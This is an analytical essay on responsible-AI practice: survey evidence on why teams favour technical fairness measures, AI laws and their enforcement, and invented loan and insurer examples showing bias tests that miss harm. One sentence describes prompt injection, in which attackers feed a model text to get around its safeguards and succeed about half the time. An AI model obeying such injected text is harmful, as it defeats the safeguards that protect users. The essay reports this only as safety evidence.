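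The survey's answers about obstacles support this view less than the interviews do. By far the most common challenge was a lack of clarity about what responsible use looks like (77%), followed by a lack of resources or tools (46%), training (39%) and incentives (37%). Only 17% mentioned a lack of support. The lack of clarity and training fits the explanation based on knowledge at least as well as this one, although some of the lack of clarity came from employers who gave no clear instructions and from AI developers who disclose little about their models. The 77% figure is also uncertain, because 27% of respondents ticked "none". The two figures add up to 104%, so either some people ticked both or one of the figures is wrong.

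### Company conditions and the odds ratio of 14.44

Smith and colleagues then tested whether people were more likely to use each practice if they said their company had ethical principles, a policy on generative AI, clear incentives, or leaders who had expressed a commitment to responsible AI. They used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and controlled for company size and industry. The results are odds ratios, and a ratio above 1 means the practice is more common among people who reported the condition.

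| Condition at the company | Lowest odds ratio among the eight practices | Highest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Ethical principles | 1.83 (privacy) | 7.06 (training) |
| Policy on generative AI | 2.20 (audits) | 14.44 (red teaming) |
| Clear incentives | 1.55 (privacy and transparency) | 4.14 |

The ratio of 14.44 doesn't mean that red teaming is 14 times as likely at a company with a policy. Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't. Suppose that 3% of people at companies without a policy do red teaming:

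- odds without a policy: 0.03 ÷ 0.97 = 0.031
- odds with a policy: 0.031 × 14.44 = 0.447
- share with a policy: 0.447 ÷ (1 + 0.447) = 0.31, or 31%

This is a tenfold rise, from 3% to 31%. The 3% is an assumption, because Smith and colleagues don't publish the starting share. A higher starting share would mean a smaller rise. From 10%, for example, the same odds ratio gives 62%, about a sixfold rise. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the difference when it describes some practices as "up to fourteen times more likely".

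A few different answers could also change the estimate substantially, because only 43 of the 303 respondents reported red teaming. If 40% of respondents had a policy at work, the assumed shares of 3% and 31% would give roughly that total, and only five or six of the 43 would come from companies without a policy. If ten did instead, the ratio would fall to about 8, ignoring the controls.

Even a precise estimate would not show that writing a policy leads to red teaming. A company might do both because it is worried about its AI. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that formal policies and adversarial testing may be part of a single company strategy, but their data can't confirm this. Respondents who know their company well may also report more of both its policies and its practices.

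Smith and colleagues conclude that high-resource practices depend more on the company, while individuals can manage low-resource ones without incentives. All the ratios were statistically significant except those linking incentives to privacy and transparency, both low-resource practices. This only weakly supports the view that rewards matter most for high-resource practices, because the smallest significant ratio for incentives was 1.87, not far above 1.55. Audits are also a difficulty, because they are a high-resource practice but had the weakest link to having a policy of all eight practices.

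The survey still gives some support to the argument about authority. Leadership commitment was associated with greater use of every practice, including the cheap ones. This fits the account of a product manager called Arjun, who told interviewers that when leaders take ethics seriously, others feel free to raise concerns. Google funded the research, and the recruitment could have influenced such answers, since a large technology company circulated the call for interviewees and some interviewees recommended others.

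### Templates that staff ignored

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a technology organisation where staff received good templates and personal coaching on responsible AI (RAI) but did not use them, which suggests that missing guidance was not the main obstacle. Between April and November 2023, the researchers observed 11 governance and project meetings and four working sessions between a governance team member and a data scientist. They also interviewed five staff members. This gave them about 22 hours of observation, which is rare in this field.

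The governance team produced workflows, training, and templates with step-by-step instructions. It also coached the data scientists, answered their questions and checked their progress. The data scientists still largely ignored the templates. One used a system design template to trace the data sources she needed for her immediate task, but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them compulsory. Another team filled them in afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied.

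In project meetings that the governance team attended, people mentioned responsible AI only once, in passing, and prioritized client deadlines. One data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately said there were none.

Lack of guidance can't explain this. Rewards and authority explain part of it, since staff did the minimum when a manager asked directly or a client wanted evidence. Nahar and colleagues place more weight on whether staff thought the harms were relevant to their projects. They suspect that news coverage had led staff to associate AI harms with race and gender, so people whose projects involved neither assumed they had nothing to assess.

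Their later experiment supports this interpretation. They used a language model to write short stories about surprising and severe harms that a participant's own system might cause. The 29 participants were practitioners, most with no particular commitment to responsible AI. Those who saw these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw more ordinary stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The stories did not change anyone's pay or authority, so motivation must depend on more than rewards. However, the participants had agreed to spend time on the exercise and had no client waiting, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would persist under a deadline.

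The field study covers one organisation. The researchers could not record meetings, so they relied on written notes, and they saw little of the staff's everyday work outside meetings. Their observations don't suggest a simple preference for technical work, because the data scientist who skipped the fairness section also skipped validation, a technical task.

### Effort ratings for 28 fairness practices

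If cost decides, practices that take less effort should be more common. *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers' Perspective*, by Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, provides ratings that can test this. The researchers surveyed 155 practitioners with machine learning experience, about three-quarters of them software engineers or data scientists. They rated 28 fairness practices for how often people apply them, how much they improve fairness and how much effort they take. The full list took too long, so it was split into three questionnaires, and only about 50 people rated each practice.

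Voria and colleagues then grouped practices that received similar answers. The four practices used most often all involve preparing data: balancing a dataset, searching it for discrimination, transforming its features, and using a training method that aims for high accuracy in each disadvantaged group. Of these four, only searching for discrimination was also among the nine practices rated highest for impact. Seven of the other eight were used with average frequency.

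Voria and colleagues suggest that practitioners may favour low-effort practices even when these do less for fairness. Their own groupings don't support this:

| Reported frequency | Number of practices | Effort ratings spread from low to high | Effort average to high | Effort towards very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards high | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| No agreement | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

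Half of the less common practices are in the lowest effort group, compared with one of the four most common. The two larger groups have identical effort ratings. If effort strongly discouraged people from using a practice, the common practices should be the easier ones.

One item on the list is close to a policy measure. It uses interviews, surveys and focus groups to find out what a system must do to be fair. Practitioners rated the effort it takes as leaning towards very high, and reported using it with average frequency. They used a purely technical practice, generating test cases for fairness, just as often, though they rated it as less effort. In this pair, neither effort nor the kind of measure made an obvious difference to how often the practices were used.

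These ratings are rough. Some people may have guessed, since only about 4% of the answers on frequency were "I have no idea", which is surprisingly few for a list that included specialised techniques such as mutation testing for unfairness. Some may also have counted ordinary engineering work as fairness work, as with data cleaning in Baldwin and colleagues' survey.

Voria and colleagues' other explanation, that data preparation fits closely into practitioners' existing work, is more convincing. The lender's developer would have to prepare the loan records even if nobody cared about fairness, so the time is already in the schedule and no director has to approve it. In this version of the argument, people avoid work that needs extra permission or extra time before release, rather than hard work in general.

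### Cost or kind

Among the six measures in the loan example, a developer can do most of the technical ones alone, while most of the policy ones need other people's time. Teams that prefer technical work and teams that prefer low-effort work would therefore rank the measures in much the same way. Their rankings would differ only for measures that break this pattern, such as technical work that takes a lot of effort or a policy measure that takes ten minutes.

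Red teaming, which is technical and takes many resources, was the least common practice in Smith and colleagues' survey. It was less than half as common as asking about a model's limits, which relies on people and takes few resources. On average, 25% of respondents used each of the three clearly technical practices and 37% used each of the three policy ones, so a general preference for technical work does not explain what they did. Average use was 39% for low-resource practices and 29% for high-resource ones, which is the order the cost view predicts.

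This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list includes no practice that is both clearly technical and cheap, and people in product management have less reason than developers to prefer technical work. Red teaming also takes skill, so a lack of knowledge could explain its low use just as well as its cost.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* offers a better comparison because it covers two kinds of technical work done by the same staff. Ethics staff had much more control over measuring harms than over fixing them. Measurement doesn't interfere with a product team's other goals, whereas a fix may remove a feature or delay a launch. One engineer's team had built a fairness metric into the platform their company uses to test product changes, but the engineer called "having people take action on it" another matter. When companies did act, they often chose quick fixes. One company introduced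 a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its main new products, and the list broke some of its other systems. Another interviewee tended to recommend fixes that a team could apply at the end of development, because collecting better data would take too long. All of these options are technical, and teams were most likely to adopt the ones that caused the least delay.

Staff training is hard to explain on either view. It isn't technical, yet 42.6% of Smith and colleagues' respondents had taken it, and it ranked near the top in Baldwin and colleagues' survey too. Smith and colleagues class it as high-resource, since a company must buy or develop the courses, so the cost view would also predict low use. That view could still explain the result if use depends more on the effort required of the employees who report it than on the company's spending. Once the lender has paid for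 an online course, a developer can finish it in an hour without delaying the loan model, and the company may require everyone to take it.

That explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the result was known, and almost any common practice can be described as easy for someone. To test it, researchers would need to measure the burdens that matter on this view. Smith and colleagues classified practices by the resources and collective support they require, and Voria and colleagues asked how much effort each one takes. Neither group asked how many people had to approve a practice or how many days it added to a release.

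## Whether legal duties change what teams do

A law can make skipping an impact assessment more expensive than doing one. It can also give compliance staff the authority to delay a release.

One developer told Nahar and colleagues that she would use templates only if they were compulsory, which fits the view that policy measures are rare because few laws have required them. A more sceptical view is that legal duties mostly produce paperwork while teams go on building as before, and this fits the case of a team that filled in the templates only for its clients.

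### Law as a lever

When Baldwin and colleagues ran their survey in August and September 2024, few developers had a legal duty to assess the harm an AI system might do. The EU's AI Act entered into force that August, but none of its duties applied yet. Colorado had passed a law requiring annual impact assessments, but it had not yet taken effect. The main exception was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has required assessments of high-risk uses of personal data since May 2018.

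Practitioners pay particular attention to privacy, as we would expect if law drives practice. Deng and colleagues found four studies that compared how practitioners rank ethical concerns, and privacy came first in all four. Studies of European practitioners also report consistently higher awareness of responsible AI, which interviewees often attributed to the GDPR. Even in research from 2019 to 2022, developers brought up privacy because of European and Californian law.

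Awareness of privacy doesn't necessarily lead to policy measures. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, the people who handled personal data still favoured technical protections.

Some evidence suggests that law also affects budgets. Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed cite the risk of breaking the law when they ask managers for money and staff, and this argument works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. Some companies write internal policies and create specialist jobs before a law applies. These accounts come largely from interviews, which can't separate the effect of an approaching law from that of growing public concern about AI in the same years.

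### Symbolic compliance

The sceptical view draws on research into older laws. Edelman studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws, and Waldman later described a similar pattern with privacy law. Deng and colleagues use this research to explain "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation adopts the procedures a law seems to require without changing what it does.

Suppose a law requires a lender to "assess and mitigate" discrimination but doesn't define either word. The lender's lawyer drafts a template and the team fills it in. When a rejected applicant sues, the lender submits the completed form as evidence that it took care. If the court accepts this, the form has protected the lender whether or not its approval rates changed, and other lenders have a good reason to copy it.

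Deng and colleagues think this may already be happening with AI. Practitioners in several studies feared that their own work was turning into box-ticking, but they blamed a lack of time and money, which a law doesn't necessarily create. A few studies looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Organisations in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Fairness testing is a technical measure, so token compliance isn't limited to policy work.

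Both views could be right about the same company. A compliance officer may use a legal duty to demand a serious assessment from one team but accept a hastily completed form from another. How teams respond depends largely on what the law requires and who checks their compliance.

### What the laws require in December 2026

| Law | Duty | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data protection impact assessment | Policy | In force since May 2018 |
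| EU AI Act | Support for staff's AI literacy | Policy | In force |
| EU AI Act | Risk management | Both | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act | Data governance, including checks for bias | Technical | Same date |
| EU AI Act | Monitoring after release | Both | Effectively the same date |
| EU AI Act | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Policy | Same date |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit by an independent auditor | Both | In force; city enforcement since July 2023 |
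| New York City's Local Law 144 | Published audit summary; notices to candidates | Policy | Same |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Policy | In force for federal institutions since April 2019 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Disclosure, explanations and records | Policy | Due on 1 January 2027; under legal challenge |

If the lender operated in the EU, the GDPR would require it to assess the model's impact before using it, because the model evaluates people automatically and the result seriously affects them. The assessment would have to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to applicants and set out the lender's safeguards. The lender would also have to ask its data protection officer for advice, if it had one, and seek applicants' views where appropriate. If a high risk remained, it would have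 to consult the data protection authority before going ahead. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But companies don't have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can't count them or judge their quality.

The AI Act goes further. It treats credit assessment of individuals as high-risk and divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data for possible bias and monitor the system after release. Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score individuals, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. They must identify who may suffer harm, describe the human oversight and provide what amounts to a basic contingency plan, which covers what they will do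 if the harm occurs and how people can complain.

None of these duties binds the lender yet. An amendment published in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the fundamental rights assessment. The monitoring duty is in another chapter, but it depends on the same definition of a high-risk system.

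One policy duty that still applies to providers and deployers is to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy (Data Protection Report, 2026). That duty took effect in February 2025, so it can't explain why staff training already ranked near the top of practitioners' answers in 2024, although some companies may have been preparing for it.

The July amendment could also remove an obstacle to bias testing, a technical measure that depends on group labels. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing certain data to detect bias.

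Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it could take effect, dropping its planned requirements for reasonable care and annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects businesses to keep using governance frameworks anyway, partly because they will have to explain AI-assisted decisions to consumers. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). LawFuel reported that a court had already suspended enforcement until after it rules on a motion in that case.

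Three other state laws apply to developers of the most capable models, not to firms like the lender. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). These laws push companies towards contingency planning, because a developer would struggle to report an incident within 72 hours without having already decided who investigates and who reports it.

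It is largely true that few laws have required policy measures, but that alone can't explain why teams use them less than technical ones. Few laws required developers to clean their data for bias in 2024 either, and many did it anyway. The lack of a legal duty matters more for policy measures because teams have less reason to adopt them voluntarily, so the legal explanation depends on the one based on cost and authority.

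### Canada's scored assessment

Of these schemes, Canada's federal directive specifies its impact assessment most precisely. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, says the directive covers about 400 federal institutions. Those institutions had until 24 June 2026 to make their existing systems comply. The directive applies to private companies only if they contract with those institutions.

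The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department's risk points, as a percentage of 169, place its system in one of four levels:

| Level | Impact | Share of the maximum risk score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26% to 50% |
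| III | High | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76% to 100% |

If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score, which can change what the directive requires. Suppose a federal agency used the loan model for a public lending scheme and scored 90 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. It would stay at Level III with 61 mitigation points (79%), but with 62 (81%) its risk score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. One more mitigation point would therefore remove that requirement, even though the same model would assess the applicants.

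The scoring also gives little weight to consultation, which accounts for 10 of the 77 mitigation points. An agency that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67, or 87% of the total, and qualify for the deduction. The directive separately requires the agency to consult its legal services unit before development begins, but that consultation doesn't include the applicants. A team that doesn't know the answer to a question is instructed to choose the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer if the question is about risk.

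These weaknesses in the arithmetic don't prove that any department has exploited them. Other parts of the scheme deal with problems common in voluntary assessments. The department must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when it can still change the plan, and again before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another named person, responsible for completing and publishing the assessment. Amendments in 2023 also require the department to publish the findings of any peer review before launch.

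Published results show outsiders which duties followed from a score. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that sorts and triages content records 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. That put the system at Level I, where the directive requires neither peer review nor notice to the people affected, and the system may decide without direct human involvement. The main remaining duty was to publish a general explanation of how the system works. Light requirements make sense for a low-risk system, but they make it more important to get the score right, and the department scores its own system.

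Early compliance seems to have been poor. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The directive was new at the time, so this is weak evidence about compliance now, but it shows that a compulsory form with a named owner doesn't produce assessments straight away.

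### How many employers published a hiring audit

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence on compliance because it requires employers to publish audit results. It covers tools that screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. An independent auditor must test each tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares either selection rates or the shares of people scoring above the median across sex and race categories, using the same kind of ratio as the lender's tester. The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

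Soon after New York City's law took effect, *NYC AI Audit Law*, by Fleischer-Black, could find public audit results from only five companies. A larger search for *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, covered 267 employers and found 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices (4%), according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), the longest search, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, often with automated features.

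Gerchick and colleagues also found gaps in follow-up. They could match only 13 of the 25 reports they found for 2023 to a report for 2024, although the law forbids employers to keep using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old.

### Non-compliance or a narrow scope

Nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so these counts can't be turned into compliance rates. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city considers this condition met if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

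Two employers could buy the same CV-scoring tool and use it differently. One might automatically reject everyone who scores below 60, while the other shows recruiters the score alongside the CV and tells them to give it no more weight than work experience. Only the first clearly needs an audit, even if the second employer's recruiters rarely interview anyone who scores below 60. An outsider can't tell from the employers' websites how each one uses the score.

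The compliance rate depends heavily on how many employers the law covers. The 14 reports would mean 70% compliance if it covered only 20 of the 267 employers, but 7% if it covered 200. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered.

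An employer may also have stopped using the tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided such tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. The law led those companies to drop the technology rather than test it, a change in practice that a count of audits does not measure.

Some employers may also be choosing not to comply. An audit showing a low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, so a lawyer might advise that publishing nothing is less risky than publishing bad results. Wright and colleagues suspected this partly because the published results looked so good, with 96% of the 386 ratios in the 13 distinct reports they analysed above 0.8, the four-fifths mark.

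That figure is weaker evidence of selective publication than it seems. The remaining 4% is about 15 ratios, so each of the 13 reports could contain one. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Many employers therefore published some unfavourable results, though others may have withheld worse ones.

### What the published audits contain

Even an employer that published an audit may have learned little from it. Three-quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used real hiring data, but 16% used test data, which the law allows when there is too little real data. Some of the test data was useless for an audit. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

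Missing information is a more common problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 150 of 300 men (50%) and 90 of 200 women (45%), a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall to 36% (90 of 250) and the ratio to 0.72. If all 50 were women it advanced, the rate would rise to 56% (140 of 250) and the ratio to 1.12.

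Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that reported how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

The law also lets employers pool their data, so the audit a company posts on its website may include few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share the same underlying results. Pooling gives an auditor more data, but two employers can set different cut-off scores for the same tool and treat the same groups very differently. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*,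 describes a Stanford study showing that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small share of the problems to breaches of the city's rules, so better compliance with the same rules would not fix most of them.

### How the city enforced the law

An employer that breaks Local Law 144 faces a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a single violation that lasts a year. Many companies would spend far less than that to avoid a violation. But an employer is penalized only if somebody finds the violation, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city when they published their study.

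The agency responsible is the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told city councillors that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for this work when the law passed, and took an "education-first" approach. She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

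The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, then examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The audit gives a simple reason for the small number of complaints, which is that 75% of auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

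The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as auditor independence and data quality. Because all of these companies had published something, the comparison can't show how many others broke the law by publishing nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was poorly placed to know because its hotline misdirected most test calls. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, but accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement as a result. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would gain customers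 from stricter enforcement.

The law also covers the city's own agencies. But according to City & State (2026), the Comptroller found in August 2026 that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools. If an agency doesn't know which tools it uses, it can't be sure which ones need an audit.

Enforcement may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a research division for complex investigations. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. If many more audits appear over the next year while the law's wording stays the same, stricter enforcement will be the most likely reason.

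### When a duty changes practice

The evidence from New York is strongest on which employers a law covers. When a duty depends on how heavily recruiters weigh a score, an employer can exempt itself, sometimes by rewriting its instructions to recruiters. The AI Act gives companies less room to do this because it lists high-risk uses. For example, a lender that scores individuals can see that credit assessment is on the list.

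The effect of a legal duty also depends on who has to carry it out. Local Law 144 places the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the tool and the data, and the employer can rely on an audit that contains little about its own hiring. Canada's directive makes a senior official responsible for each assessment. Deng and colleagues report that companies often leave it unclear who is responsible for documentation, so naming someone should help. The directive's slow start suggests that this isn't enough, though.

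Penalties seem to have done little in New York without inspection. A company that expects nobody to check will compare the cost of an audit, and the lawsuits it might provoke, with a fine it is unlikely to pay. Some employers responded to the law before anyone enforced it, by publishing an audit or giving up the tool, which fits Deng and colleagues' finding that companies react to the prospect of scrutiny. It is less clear whether that reaction lasts once they learn that nobody will inspect them, and the drop from 25 reports to 13 matched ones a year later suggests it may not.

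No study has compared similar companies under duties that differ in only one of these respects, so their relative importance is uncertain. Even all of them together would not guarantee a better system, because a company can comply fully with a duty that requires too little. If Local Law 144 covered lending, the lender could publish its original ratio of 0.58 every year and leave the model unchanged. Deng and colleagues recommend that laws require organisations to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. The lender would then have to explain in writing why it kept the model.

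## Whether relying on technical measures leaves risks uncovered

Reweighing the training records got people in group B loans, which publishing a poor ratio every year would not have done. If technical measures like this prevent most of the harm, it matters little that teams write impact assessments or contingency plans less often. But if technical measures cannot address some harms, a team that relies on them will miss those harms however carefully it works.

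### The case for technical measures

Technical measures act directly on the system. But a paragraph in an impact assessment about wrongful loan refusals helps applicants only if someone reads it and then changes the model or how loan officers use it.

Other people can also check technical work. Two testers with the same model and the same 500 applications will both get a ratio of 0.81, whereas two analysts may disagree about how serious a refusal is and have no way to settle it. The tester can repeat the comparison whenever the developer changes the model. Testing may also find problems that nobody suspected, while a written assessment lists the harms its writers can imagine. For example, a comparison of errors could show that the model refuses 30% of the reliable borrowers in group B.

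Technical measures can be combined so that one catches what another misses. Developers of the most capable models filter model output, monitor use after release and train models to refuse harmful requests, an approach that *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls defence in depth. If each of three safeguards misses a fifth of harmful cases, and their misses are unrelated, only 0.8% of cases get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Actual safeguards let more through. In prompt injection, an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards, and developers report that attackers with ten attempts still succeed about half the time. The report also says it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm.

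The 0.8% figure holds only if the three safeguards' misses are unrelated. If all three are built on the same mistaken assumption, they can miss the same people, and up to a fifth of harmful cases may get through.

### A model that passes its bias test and still does harm

A health insurer might want to offer a visiting nurse to members who need a lot of care. If its records show who used care but not who needed it, the developer might train a model to predict heavy use instead. Researchers make the same substitution. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its datasets as a way to predict healthcare needs, but the dataset's favourable label is "utilizer".

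In this invented case, many members of group B live far from any clinic. Group B has twice as many seriously ill members as group A, but half of those members rarely see a doctor. To keep the arithmetic simple, all heavy users are seriously ill, and the model makes offers only to heavy users.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Seriously ill | 200 | 400 |
| Heavy users of care | 200 | 200 |
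| Offered a nurse | 160 | 160 |
| Share of all members offered a nurse | 16% | 16% |
| Share of heavy users offered a nurse | 80% | 80% |
| Share of seriously ill members offered a nurse | 80% | 40% |

The model selects the same share of each group, so the selection-rate ratio is 1.0. It also passes the equal opportunity test, because the test counts heavy users as the people who deserve an offer, and the model finds 80% of them in each group. But the model misses 240 seriously ill people in group B, compared with 40 in group A.

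Cleaning the training data by reweighing would leave them unchanged, because heavy use is equally common in both groups and every weight is therefore 1. Monitoring would show a stable model. All three measures rely on the same label, so they miss the same people.

A fairer scheme could even fail the test. If the insurer allocated its 320 places by illness, about 107 would go to group A and 213 to group B, and 53% of the seriously ill people in each group would get a nurse. The selection rates would be 10.7% and 21.3%, a ratio of 0.50.

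Critics object that a test measures only what somebody has chosen to measure. The insurer cannot learn from the model's properties whether a clinic in group B's district would do more good than a scheme run by a model. The definition of need had already excluded people who rarely see a doctor before the developer opened the file. And if the insurer does discover the gap, offering a nurse to 80% of the seriously ill in both groups would take 480 places instead of 320, and a test result doesn't give anyone the authority to pay for the other 160.

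A tester with records of illness, instead of records of use, would see the gap of 80% against 40%, so the objection goes too far if it means that no test could find it. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) supports this for models that trace the outlines of objects in pictures. The models learned from outlines that were too small, and comparing their output with correct outlines showed the bias and its direction much more clearly. Several standard fairness methods did little about the problem. On a dataset of faces, they left the gap in accuracy at around 12% under the most extreme bias, about the same as with ordinary training.

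Correct labels are not always available, though. To get them, the insurer would have to examine people who seldom go to a doctor. That is expensive, and nobody will pay for it until someone doubts the label.

### How often bias mitigation works

Even when the label is sound, a technical measure may not do what the team hopes. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which run many methods on the same tasks. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is an early and very broad benchmark. It tested 17 versions of 12 methods on eight prediction tasks, on subjects such as income, reoffending and credit, using seven types of model. This gave 938 combinations, each run 50 times.

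| Outcome after applying a method | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Fairness improved, average of four measures | 46% |
| Fairness improved, judged by selection rates | 59% |
| Fairness improved, judged by both kinds of wrong answer | 24% |
| Predictive performance fell, average of 11 measures | 53% |
| Fairness and performance both got worse | 25% |

A team that checks only approval rates would therefore report success more than twice as often as a team that checks errors.

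The 53% figure may make the losses in performance seem larger than they are, because it includes every statistically significant drop, and with 50 runs even a slight drop can be significant. Most of these drops also counted as large (42% of all cases), but "large" is relative to how much the results vary between runs. If accuracy normally varies by half a percentage point, a fall of 0.4 points counts as large.

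The newer study, also led by Chen, reports how large the changes are and who gains and loses. It covers eight methods, five of them recent, on the same five datasets. In the tasks with one protected characteristic, such as sex or race, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose in 64.1% of cases and fell in 3.1%. The favoured group's rate fell in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%.

Reweighing, the method in the loan example, followed this pattern closely. Its average results across 32 tasks were:

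| | Before | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured group, share selected | 48.9% | 44.6% |
| Disadvantaged group, share selected | 34.8% | 38.5% |
| Favoured group, share of qualified people selected | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| Disadvantaged group, share of qualified people selected | 60.5% | 66.1% |

The ratio of the average selection rates rises from 0.71 to 0.86, which would take a lender past the four-fifths mark. But about 58 of every 1,000 qualified people in the favoured group lose a favourable decision, while about 55 in every 1,000 in the disadvantaged group gain one. Because "qualified" is based on the records, neither the benchmark nor the lender's file can show whether the 58 lost an unfair advantage or a decision they deserved.

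This trade-off can be avoided. Chen and colleagues also applied the most effective recent method to the disadvantaged group alone, leaving the favoured group's results unchanged. The disadvantaged group kept its gains, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 under the original method, so a lender with 1,000 applicants would make about ten more loans. Although neither group lost anything, this version scored worse than the original on the gap in selection rates in 16 of the 32 tasks and better in only one, so a team choosing by that metric alone would usually reject it.

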